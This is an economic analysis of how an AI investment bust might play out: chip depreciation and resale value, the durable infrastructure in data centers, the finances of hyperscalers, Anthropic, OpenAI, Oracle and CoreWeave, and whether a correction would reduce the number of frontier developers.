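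In a glut, a buyer would base an offer on what the chip can still earn, not on either figure in the accounts. Suppose the chip costs 50 cents an hour to power and house, and its owner can rent it out for 7,000 hours a year for two more years. At $2 an hour, it would earn $21,000 after those costs. If a glut cut the rent to 80 cents, it would earn $4,200, less than half of even the lower figure in the accounts. A 60% fall in the rent would therefore cut the chip's value by 80%, and a cautious buyer would offer less than $4,200 to allow for interest and risk.

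The assumed useful lives of assets have a large effect on reported profits. Companies once depreciated steel mills and rail track over 40 to 45 years, whereas hyperscalers depreciate their AI hardware over five or six, according to Fortune (2026). The National Law Review found that many technology companies lengthened the assumed lives of their servers between 2020 and 2024. In 2025, Amazon cut the life of some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta lengthened its assumed life to 5.5 years, which reduced its depreciation by $2.29 billion in nine months, according to Hudson Labs.

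The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026) sensibly objects in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that an old chip that still works doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough.

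Kshirsagar sees long accounting lives for chips as a hidden subsidy that lets hyperscalers and their partners charge low prices while customers are choosing suppliers. But assuming a longer life doesn't give a company more cash. It helps only if the higher reported profits lead investors to supply money more cheaply, and the public argument over chip lives suggests that many investors know about the assumption.

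In a shortage, owners can recover their money well before either accounting life ends. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) examines a rack (cabinet) of 72 Nvidia chips that costs $4.5 million, including its share of the data center. At October 2025 list prices, the rack would pay for itself in about a year. Large customers pay less than list price. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts a six-year contract for a slightly newer chip at about $4 an hour. At that rent, the same rack would take about two years to pay for itself. Both estimates hold only if the rack is in use almost all the time, and in a bust it might not be.

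### Which parts of a data center would outlast a bust?

Carpinelli and colleagues also split the $4.5 million by component. The lives below for chips, power and cooling are those at Jean Zay.

| Part | Cost per rack | Share | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack with 72 AI chips | $3.00 million | 67% | 5–6 years of heavy use, then lighter work |
| Electrical systems | $0.53 million | 12% | 25 years |
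| Cooling | $0.38 million | 8% | 20 years |
| Building | $0.24 million | 5% | Several decades |
| Land | $0.12 million | 3% | No fixed limit |
| Other | $0.24 million | 5% | Varies |

About 28% of the money therefore goes on things that should last 20 years or more. Kshirsagar cites a McKinsey forecast that puts power, cooling and construction at 40%. Even at 28%, the long-lived share of the hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 would be about $200 billion, compared with the telecom boom's $90 billion of fiber, which would be very roughly $170 billion in today's money. The $200 billion includes some spending unrelated to AI, but a bust would still leave a lot of durable equipment behind.

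A newcomer that bought a data center's land, building, power and cooling at half price would still have to fill it with chips, so the total cost of each rack would fall by only 14%, from $4.5 million to about $3.9 million. Buyers of dark fiber, by contrast, mainly had to add lasers and switches.

A data center's power connection may be worth more than it cost to install. Nishball and colleagues found in July 2026 that even neoclouds with financial backing had trouble finding data center space, and local opposition is making new sites harder to build. If politics or a credit shortage stopped construction, a site with power would be valuable, and a hyperscaler could outbid most newcomers for it. If customers disappeared instead, there would be plenty of empty sites. Some would need expensive changes long before they wore out, because AI racks keep needing more power and better cooling.

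### What could a newcomer do with old chips?

The easiest use for an old chip is running a model that someone else has trained. By March 2026, Cao and colleagues could have rebuilt their cluster of 128 old V100 chips from used parts for $22,000, compared with $600,000 for a new server with eight B200s. They first tested a model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. With long inputs, the cluster processed 224,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 63,000 for a single B200. But on recorded chatbot conversations, the single B200 was twice as fast as the entire cluster.

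A 70-billion-parameter model was too large for one V100, so the researchers divided it among as many as 80 chips, each of which did part of the calculation and passed the result to the next. The cluster produced about 1,500 tokens a second, while eight B200s produced 37,000.

Old V100s appear to cost more per token than new B200s at both American and Chinese electricity prices when the comparison includes complete servers. Counting only the chips for the V100s but the complete server for the B200s, the V100s cost $0.26 per million tokens over three years at American prices, compared with $0.18 for the B200s. At Chinese prices, the V100s cost $0.12 on that basis, compared with $0.17, but including the full $22,000 for the V100 hardware raises their cost to about $0.22.

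Used A100s did much better, costing $0.07 per million tokens in the United States and $0.06 in China, and electricity was a small part of that. These figures also exclude the rest of the server, but the owner of eight A100s could spend close to $90,000 on it before new B200s became cheaper. A five- or six-year-old chip may therefore still be competitive at American electricity prices, but an eight-year-old one isn't, even where electricity is cheap.

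The efficiency gap was also smaller than the one Kshirsagar cites, from an index on which Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient as the previous generation. In the 70-billion-parameter test, the previous-generation H100 used only about 1.3 times as much electricity per token as the Blackwell B200. The older A100 used about 2.4 times as much, and the V100 about 40 times. The newest systems probably have a bigger advantage on the largest models, which SemiAnalysis says run best on them.

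A bust would also weaken the argument about scarce power. An old chip takes electricity from a newer one only if the data center has no power to spare. Based on Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, each chip costs about 30 cents an hour to operate, so an owner with unused space gains from any rent above that. The chips would probably stay on the market at low prices, as bankrupt railroads did.

A newcomer could also do *fine-tuning*, which adapts an existing model with some extra training. Renting 64 H100s for a week would cost about $25,000 at March 2026 prices and under $9,000 at 80 cents an hour per chip. Companies already use H100s for fine-tuning and for training small and medium-sized models. A newcomer would need a model to start from, which an open-weight developer could supply.

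Frontier training requires far more chips working together. By their specifications, 50,000 B200s can do as many calculations per second as about 114,000 H100s or 900,000 V100s. SemiAnalysis reports that H100s can still be the best value for some training, but the newcomer would need tens of thousands of them in one place, connected by a fast network. Few bankruptcies would put such a cluster up for sale, and the bidders would mostly be large companies.

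Most newcomers would rent chips rather than buy them. Kshirsagar notes that the owner of a used chip needs power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are the same companies that already have too many chips. Renters don't need to supply these themselves, but renting was difficult in mid-2026. Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year contracts, and some wanted the full price in advance. Providers had competed hard for customers before the shortage, so a bust would probably bring back easier terms. Chips would be cheap for a shorter period than fiber was. Those bought in 2026 might remain useful into the early 2030s, or for less time if Nvidia responded to weak sales by cutting the price of new ones.

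### Who would keep the gains?

Charging by use does not in itself let a cloud company take its customers' profits. Factories pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour and keep what they earn by using it. Kshirsagar stresses that regulators limit what utilities can charge, but competition between suppliers can also limit prices. Competition between cloud companies hasn't yet pushed prices down to the cost of hardware and electricity. Together AI, which runs models for other companies, charged $0.88 per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model, several times Cao and colleagues' estimate of that cost on new B200s. Some of the difference pays for staff, software and idle time.

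Models also lose value as competitors release better ones, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). A company that stops improving its model therefore can't keep its position for long. If a bust left fewer rivals to release better models, the survivors would be under less pressure to improve theirs.

Kshirsagar's strongest point is that suppliers compete with their customers. Microsoft and Google sell office software, and they also sell access to AI models to other companies that make office software. Netflix ran its own software on the servers it rented from Amazon, but a company that builds on a rented model depends on the supplier for much of what its product does. Kshirsagar has less evidence that suppliers study customers' usage to decide what to copy. He describes what Microsoft and Google could observe but gives no case in which either did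 this with AI.

He also presents OpenAI and Anthropic as subordinate to the hyperscalers that back them. That view was already too simple in 2025, when OpenAI had, by his own count, signed $22.4 billion in contracts with CoreWeave.

Nvidia is the clearest example of an infrastructure supplier taking a share of its customers' income. It guarantees some neoclouds a minimum rent on their chips for about six years, in exchange for part of anything they earn above it. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud charges $6.75 an hour for a chip with a guaranteed rent of $3.68. If Nvidia's share is 40%, it receives $1.23 of the $3.07 difference, and over six years it would take about 18% of the neocloud's revenue. The guarantee also lets smaller neoclouds borrow when lenders would otherwise refuse them. Nvidia has a reason to keep them in business because the hyperscalers are designing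 their own chips.

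## Which AI companies could survive a sharp fall in investment?

The hyperscalers are the most likely to survive, because much of their cash goes into construction they could slow down. Anthropic has promised to pay far more for compute than its current revenue would cover, but it raised enough money in 2026 to keep paying for several years. OpenAI publishes no accounts, and the few figures reporters have obtained look weaker than Anthropic's. Neoclouds are in the most danger, because they depend on both customer payments and continued lending. Oracle has an established software business, as the hyperscalers do, but its AI contracts depend heavily on OpenAI.

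### Hyperscalers could cut their own spending

A company's *free cash flow* is the cash from its operations minus its capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2026, it was negative at three of the four hyperscalers: about –$33.5 billion at Amazon, –$9.1 billion at Alphabet and –$2.1 billion at Meta, according to the Chinese news report *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Microsoft's was $18.6 billion, partly because late deliveries held its spending to $45 billion instead of the planned $50 billion.

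None of the three was losing money on its main business. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on revenue of $46 billion. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion, but its capex was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash from its operations, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. It more than covered the shortfall by selling $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of debt. AI caused only part of the shortfall, since Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine that quarter.

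If Alphabet had halved its capex, it would have had about $17 billion left over. A 6% cut would have closed Meta's gap. But neither company could cut that fast, because companies order chips and buildings long in advance. Alphabet's spending is also about to rise. To meet its 2026 plan, it has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, $20–30 billion more than its operations brought in during the third quarter.

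Arete Research forecasts that capex will take nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026, according to Saxena's *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (2026). A similar estimate of about 94% is attributed to the bond manager PIMCO but is hard to trace to anything PIMCO published. The rating agency S&P expects negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for a group of six companies that also includes Oracle and SpaceX, with a recovery only by 2029.

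Lenders are relying on that recovery. The investment firm Apollo, which itself helps finance AI chips, points out in *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* that forecasters expect the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to rise from $600 billion to $2 trillion. If it grew much less, the hyperscalers would have to build less or borrow on worse terms, but they would still have income from advertising, retail and office software to pay their debts.

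### Why Anthropic's losses look so large

Two weeks after the worst day of the autumn sell-off, investors were still eager to fund at least one frontier developer. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It had planned to charge $70–78 a share (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), but it charged $83, and the shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

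Anthropic had to publish its accounts to list its shares. They show a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but almost none of that loss was cash the company had spent.

Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which work like the convertible bonds that Amazon sold in 2000. Suppose an investor pays a company $100 for a note that converts into ten shares, each worth $10. If the shares rise to $50, the note is worth $500. The company now owes the investor something worth $400 more than before, so it may have to report a $400 loss, although it has paid nobody. This kind of loss grows as the company becomes more valuable. When the investor converts the note, the company issues ten new shares and the debt disappears. The other shareholders bear the cost, because they now own a smaller part of the company.

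| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion |
| Cash from operations | $3.9 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $0.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | About $3.5 billion |

The cash figures in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) show that Anthropic took in more cash than it spent during the same six months in which it reported a very large loss. It did worse in 2025. Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026) reports that the company lost more than $8 billion on its operations that year and had a net loss of about $42 billion, roughly $34 billion of which came from a similar accounting charge.

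Operating losses can include non-cash items too. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million operating loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's two main reasons. One was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other was $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, for much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. The compute was a real expense, and the higher prices help explain why developers sign contracts lasting many years.

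### What Anthropic has promised to pay

News stories often put Anthropic's compute commitments at "at least $518 billion." The number comes from a confidential draft of its prospectus that Reuters saw in September, in a story carried as KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). About 80% of the money was due whether or not Anthropic used the compute, and the individual contracts show where that share comes from:

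| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely not |
| Google | $111.1 billion | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No, on similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | Not stated |

The first four rows add up to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total, but that total was out of date by November. Anthropic's November 10 filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute and running as late as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic had given a slightly lower total a week earlier, which excluded a further $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes'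 *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The 80% share applies only to the older list and may not hold for the newer one.

The timing of Anthropic's payments matters more than the total. It owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. In June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to move large customers onto contracts with fixed minimum payments by offering lower prices.

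The company's main protection against a bad year is its savings, which should have come to roughly $200 billion after the listing. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments before the listing at $122 billion. Nearly all of the $81.3 billion raised in the listing should have gone to the company, since existing shareholders planned to sell under 3% of the shares on offer.

Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, while staff and other costs took $15 billion. If it paid its compute commitments on schedule and raised no more money, it would, by a rough calculation, run out of cash during 2030. If its revenue halved at once, it would run out some time in 2029. Both dates assume that the payments due after September 2027 are spread evenly and that Anthropic cancels nothing. Even so, Anthropic would have longer in a crash like that of 2001 than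 Amazon had, without changing any of its contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed nine times out of ten. This is sensible if the forecasts are good, but in a bust everybody's forecasts turn out too high. Telecom executives who believed the traffic forecasts of the 1990s could have planned just as cautiously and still built too much.

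### OpenAI has larger contracts than its known revenue supports

*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (AIStockWire, 2026) counts $730.4 billion in compute contracts signed by OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. This total takes contracts at face value and includes some maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could cancel more of its contracts than Anthropic could.

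The latest revenue figure is also old. Augment Pulse cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around –122%, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. Some of its costs may have been non-cash.

AI companies' finances can change a lot in two quarters. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, less than OpenAI's, and had more than tripled by the third. OpenAI's finances may have improved too. But unless they changed a great deal over the year, OpenAI relies much more than Anthropic on new investment, so a correction would be more dangerous for it.

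### Oracle and CoreWeave

AIStockWire lists about $300 billion in AI compute contracts for Oracle, all of it from OpenAI. That is more than five times Oracle's revenue in its financial year to May 2025. Oracle has to build the data centers first and will get its money back over years, so if OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would own a lot of equipment and still owe much of what it cost. Thousands of companies would still be paying for Oracle's databases, and that income might be enough to carry it through a renegotiation.

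CoreWeave has no such business to fall back on. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $2,575 million and an operating loss of $49 million before paying $640 million in interest, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (2026). Interest took about a quarter of its revenue. If the average interest rate on its loans were 9%, it would owe about $28 billion, and it would owe more if lower rates on older loans brought the average below 9%.

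CoreWeave recently borrowed at 9.12%, and a landlord building a data center for it had borrowed at 9.875%. Amazon's cloud division kept 39 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, and Google's kept 36. Cape Fear Advisors attributes the difference to which layers of the business each company owns. The large cloud companies spent years securing sites and power, while CoreWeave has to pay others for much of both.

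CoreWeave's customers pay a fixed price, so unlike a company that rents out chips by the hour, it would not lose income from a fall in chip rents until its contracts ended. It could not survive for long if a large customer stopped paying, or if a loan came due before the customer's contract had earned enough to repay it. If CoreWeave had to replace $28 billion of loans at an interest rate three percentage points higher, it would pay another $840 million a year, about 8% of its current revenue. Lenders normally charge higher rates when they are worried about a company, and the extra interest weakens the company and makes them more worried.

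### How trouble would spread

AI companies are often one another's investors, lenders and customers. Suppose a cloud company invests in an AI developer, which spends all the money on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company gets the full amount back as revenue and also owns shares in the developer, though nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. This is an ordinary investment if the developer later finds plenty of customers, but if it doesn't, the cloud company loses both the developer's business and the value of its shares in the developer at the same time.

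Amazon has this kind of relationship with Anthropic. It invested $8.0 billion in convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and can invest up to $5.0 billion more, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It also offers Anthropic a line of credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute and would end in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing. By my arithmetic above, a sharp fall in revenue would leave Anthropic needing that credit at about the time it ends.

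Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on whether Anthropic meets revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic missed them, it could lose money from Google just when it was getting less from customers. Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's largest sources of revenue, since they sell its models through their clouds (PitchBook, 2026). If either company scaled back its dealings with Anthropic, Anthropic would lose sales and funding at the same time.

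Broadcom, which supplies chips designed by Google, is exposed in a different way. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have arranged $71 billion of debt through separate companies that buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Forkast. Broadcom has guaranteed part of the future value of the chips behind about $30 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for too little, Broadcom would have to make up some of the lenders' loss. It would probably be selling fewer new chips by then, so it would have less money to cover that loss.

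Other terms would delay trouble. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes cover rent on Anthropic's chips, and the 9% interest is added to the debt, so Anthropic needs less cash in the early years. But if the full amount were outstanding for five years, the debt would grow to about $65 billion. Lucent's loans to telecom companies also kept those customers buying for a while, but left Lucent with bigger losses when they failed.

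A crisis could start with OpenAI paying Oracle late. Oracle would then order fewer chips, and its lenders would look for other companies that relied on OpenAI. CoreWeave would be one of the main ones, and its next loan would become more expensive or impossible to get. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, including some it bought for $2 billion in January 2026, and guarantees the rents of other neoclouds. Within a few months, Nvidia could face lower sales, a loss on its CoreWeave shares and claims on its guarantees.

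The hyperscalers would suffer too, but less. Microsoft's cloud and software customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, and OpenAI's $250 billion commitment could account for over a third of that. Losing OpenAI's business would hurt Microsoft's growth and leave it with spare data centers, but Microsoft would still have enough cash to pay its debts.

Which suppliers lose business first would depend more on their contracts than on the quality of their compute. A developer in financial difficulty cancels the contracts it can, so xAI could lose Anthropic's business after 90 days while Google continued to collect its minimum payment for years.

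### What a developer can do when it runs short

A hypothetical developer receives 40 a year from customers and raises 5 from investors. It spends 10 on staff and other costs, owes 28 in fixed compute payments and pays 7 for compute it can cancel. Then its customer revenue falls to 32 and the investors stop funding it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From customers | 40 | 32 |
| From investors | 5 | 0 |
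| Staff and other costs | –10 | –10 |
| Fixed compute payments | –28 | –28 |
| Cancellable compute | –7 | 0 |
| Cash left over | 0 | –6 |

The developer has cancelled everything it can and is still short by 6. If the cancelled compute was serving customers, its receipts may fall further. It could move computers from research to customers, but it would still owe the 28. Research is a large part of a real developer's bill. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn.

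Leaving aside a government rescue, these are its main options:

| Option | What it would take | Who has the stronger position |
|---|---|---|
| Use savings | 6 for every year the slump lasts | The developer |
| Cut staff and other costs | A cut of 60% | Managers, until the best researchers leave |
| Raise prices | A rise of 19% without losing any customers | Customers, if a rival is as good |
| Rent out spare compute | Permission from the supplier, and rent of 6 | The supplier first, then the renters |
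| Renegotiate fixed payments | A supplier that accepts 22 instead of 28 | Depends on whether it can find another customer |
| Borrow | A lender that trusts next year's revenue | The lender |
| Sell shares | A buyer for shares in a shrinking company | The buyer |
| Sell the company or default | Agreement on a price, or a court case | The buyer, or the creditors |

The supplier might agree to a lower price, depending on how scarce compute is. If compute is scarce, the supplier can rent the computers to someone else for 28 or more and has no reason to accept less. In a glut, it might get only 14 for them. Accepting 22 from the developer would then cost it 6 a year, while letting the developer fail would cost it 14. The developer is therefore in a better bargaining position in a general bust than if it alone were in trouble.

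A deal is harder to reach with several suppliers. Four suppliers owed 7 each would all be better off if each gave up 1.5. But each would prefer the other three to give up 2 while it collected its full 7, and the talks may fail because each is waiting for the others to concede.

A supplier that competes with an AI developer could also accept lower payments in exchange for cheap shares, the exclusive right to sell the developer's models, or a say in what the developer builds next. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models that compete with Anthropic's, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that their interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

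Anthropic has some protection against investors taking control by buying its shares. Its founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, and its business partners mainly hold shares without votes. But a supplier could still ask for influence in a compute contract, and a developer short of money may have to agree.

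## Would a correction reduce the number of frontier developers?

A mild slowdown probably wouldn't reduce the number of frontier developers, but a collapse in expected AI revenue probably would. It might leave two or three American frontier developers where there were four or five in late 2026. OpenAI would be in the most danger, because it loses a lot of money and has no rich parent company. Meta and SpaceX could afford to keep training models but might decide to stop. The industry was already concentrating while money was plentiful, though, so a correction would not cause every later exit.

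### How many frontier developers are there?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, in Nvidia H100 equivalents, five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Who controls it | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | 1.74 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 1.58 million | 26% |
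| Anthropic | Its founders, with 50.1% of most votes | 1.19 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 1.00 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX | 0.62 million | 10% |

These shares give an HHI of about 2,200, not far above the 2,000 for five companies with equal shares. The estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have been ahead of OpenAI.

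Sales are much more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates that Anthropic received 55% of what businesses spent on connecting their own software to language models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. The HHI therefore rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100 during a year of record investment.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic. The Decoder reported that an earlier survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of business spending on models at about 56%. Each firm's survey ranked the company it had invested in first, but both found that the same three companies dominated the market. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, which suggests that Menlo's ranking is right for late 2026.

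Use is less concentrated than spending. OpenRouter gives software developers access to models from dozens of companies. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 31% of the service's tokens in early December 2025 and 73% in the week of November 9, 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending on the service. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, however, and Menlo estimates that open models account for only 19% of business use.

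Meta reached the frontier recently. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) calls Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, Meta's first model at the level of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. SpaceXAI is not among these four, so the count is four or five depending on how strict the test is. Some commentators already see only two serious competitors, but they disagree about which two. In late November, Parekh chose Anthropic and OpenAI because their best public models were tied on Epoch AI's capability index. Eight days later, Pejic (2026) chose Anthropic and Google in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*.

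### The case that a bust would leave fewer

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railroad-style bust could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In an earlier article, which PYMNTS summarized, he argued that AI was consolidating around companies that already controlled data, computing power and distribution.

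The American railroads are a reasonable precedent for the warning, with one important difference in who the creditors are. After 1893 it was mainly bankers who took over the failed lines, because they represented the creditors. An AI developer's largest creditors are often its suppliers. If OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay its debts, cloud and chip companies might have the most influence over its future, and some of them also compete with it.

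The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued more broadly in 2025 that cloud companies gain however AI turns out. It reasoned that if compute stays scarce, they control the supply, and if models become more efficient, each answer costs less to produce and customers ask for more. AI Now points to the day in January 2025 when a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors. Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%, while those of Amazon and Meta rose.

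OpenRouter's figures support the claim about efficiency, at least until the autumn. Between early January and late November 2026, the average price of a token fell 84%, but customers used 52 times as many, so their spending grew 8.4-fold. Since early October, however, spending has not kept pace with use. AI Now's argument also omits the most important case in a bust, when compute is plentiful and customers don't want more. Cloud companies would then have idle data centers, and the hyperscalers have spent far more on data centers since AI Now made its argument. The hyperscalers would probably survive, but "the house always wins" is too strong.

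*Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, gives a reason to expect concentration with or without a bust. It describes fierce competition among the leading developers, but also economies of scale and scope that may push the market toward fewer companies. A developer pays to train a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers, for almost any kind of work.

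Suppose that staying at the frontier costs $25 billion a year, however many customers a developer has, and that serving customers takes 30 cents of each dollar they pay. A developer then needs about $36 billion in revenue to break even. If customers spend $180 billion a year, the market can support five developers of equal size. If spending drops to $110 billion, it can support three. If spending stays at $180 billion but the cost of staying at the frontier doubles, it can support only two.

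The last case requires only that costs grow faster than revenue, which can happen without a bust. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in one quarter of 2026. OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year. So far revenue has kept up. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If that growth stopped, they would have to stop increasing their compute budgets too. Like the companies in Sutton's model, they choose how much to spend on quality, so they might all survive by cutting back together. Alphabet would have less need to cut because it has advertising income.

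### The case that it wouldn't

The obvious buyers may not be able to afford a frontier developer. Three of the four hyperscalers had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. In Senate testimony, West (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley projection that large technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. If that fell by 80%, OpenAI would still cost $250 billion, more than Amazon's capex budget for 2026. A buyer could pay with its own shares, but they would probably have fallen too. Buyers are therefore unlikely to purchase a large developer outright early in a bust, though they could more easily buy part of one or buy a small one.

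Developers can also raise money from the public. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing, including shares it sold privately at the same time. Pejic puts the total at $107 billion. The public sale alone accounts for $81.3 billion of this. The other $26–36 billion, added to the roughly $200 billion in savings that Anthropic had after the public sale, might keep it going for another three to six months in a slump. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's example that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute.

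Anthropic's example may not apply to OpenAI. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that OpenAI raised the money in November at a valuation below the $1.4 trillion it had first sought. Pejic describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap." A *down round*, a sale of shares at a lower price than earlier investors paid, makes the next investors more doubtful. Investors who want to own an AI developer can now buy shares in Anthropic, whose operating loss in the third quarter was about one twenty-fourth of OpenAI's. That implies a loss of around $14 billion at OpenAI, so the $11 billion would cover less than one quarter's loss. Some of the loss may be non-cash, and OpenAI had announced another $110 billion of investment in February. Still, access to the stock market protects a developer that listed before a crash and may make it harder for the next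 one to list.

Falling costs give newcomers only limited help in reaching the frontier. The price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to research described by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A small company can therefore match last year's best model for much less than it cost to develop, but matching this year's best model costs more than ever. Companies selling cheaper models may even reduce the number of developers at the frontier, because lower prices leave frontier developers with less revenue to pay for the next model. Open models cost businesses an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed ones, according to Menlo. Patience points out that open models can hold down everyone's prices without winning much of the market.

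New developers can also form when staff leave existing ones, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. A bust would make it easier to hire researchers and rent chips, but much harder to raise the billions that frontier training now takes. xAI, founded in 2023, is the youngest independent startup among Epoch AI's five, and Elon Musk could raise money for it more easily than almost any other founder could. After a crash, I expect the number of frontier developers would recover much more slowly than the number of small AI companies, which might rebound quickly, as the number of websites did after 2001.

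Chinese developers draw on different investors, so an American credit crisis would not cut off their funding directly. They already have American customers, and Chinese models account for 89% of American businesses' spending on open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi alone accounts for 61%, according to the Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). But open models get only 4% of all business spending on models, so the Chinese share of the total is under 4%. They also have less compute. About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese developers are the most likely source of new competition after an American bust, though their models would probably be slightly behind the frontier.

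### Three ways to lose a competitor

In a *merger*, one owner takes control of both companies' budgets. According to Epoch AI, xAI had been the only major independent developer that owned most of its compute. SpaceX bought xAI and now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. Each year, SpaceX can decide whether to train its own models on its chips or rent the chips to competitors. An independent xAI would have found that choice much harder to make.

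A merger's effect on concentration depends on the buyer. If Alphabet bought Anthropic, the five developers would become four and their HHI, measured on compute, would rise from about 2,200 to 3,200. If Amazon bought Anthropic, Anthropic would still lose its independence, but neither number would change because Amazon is not one of the five.

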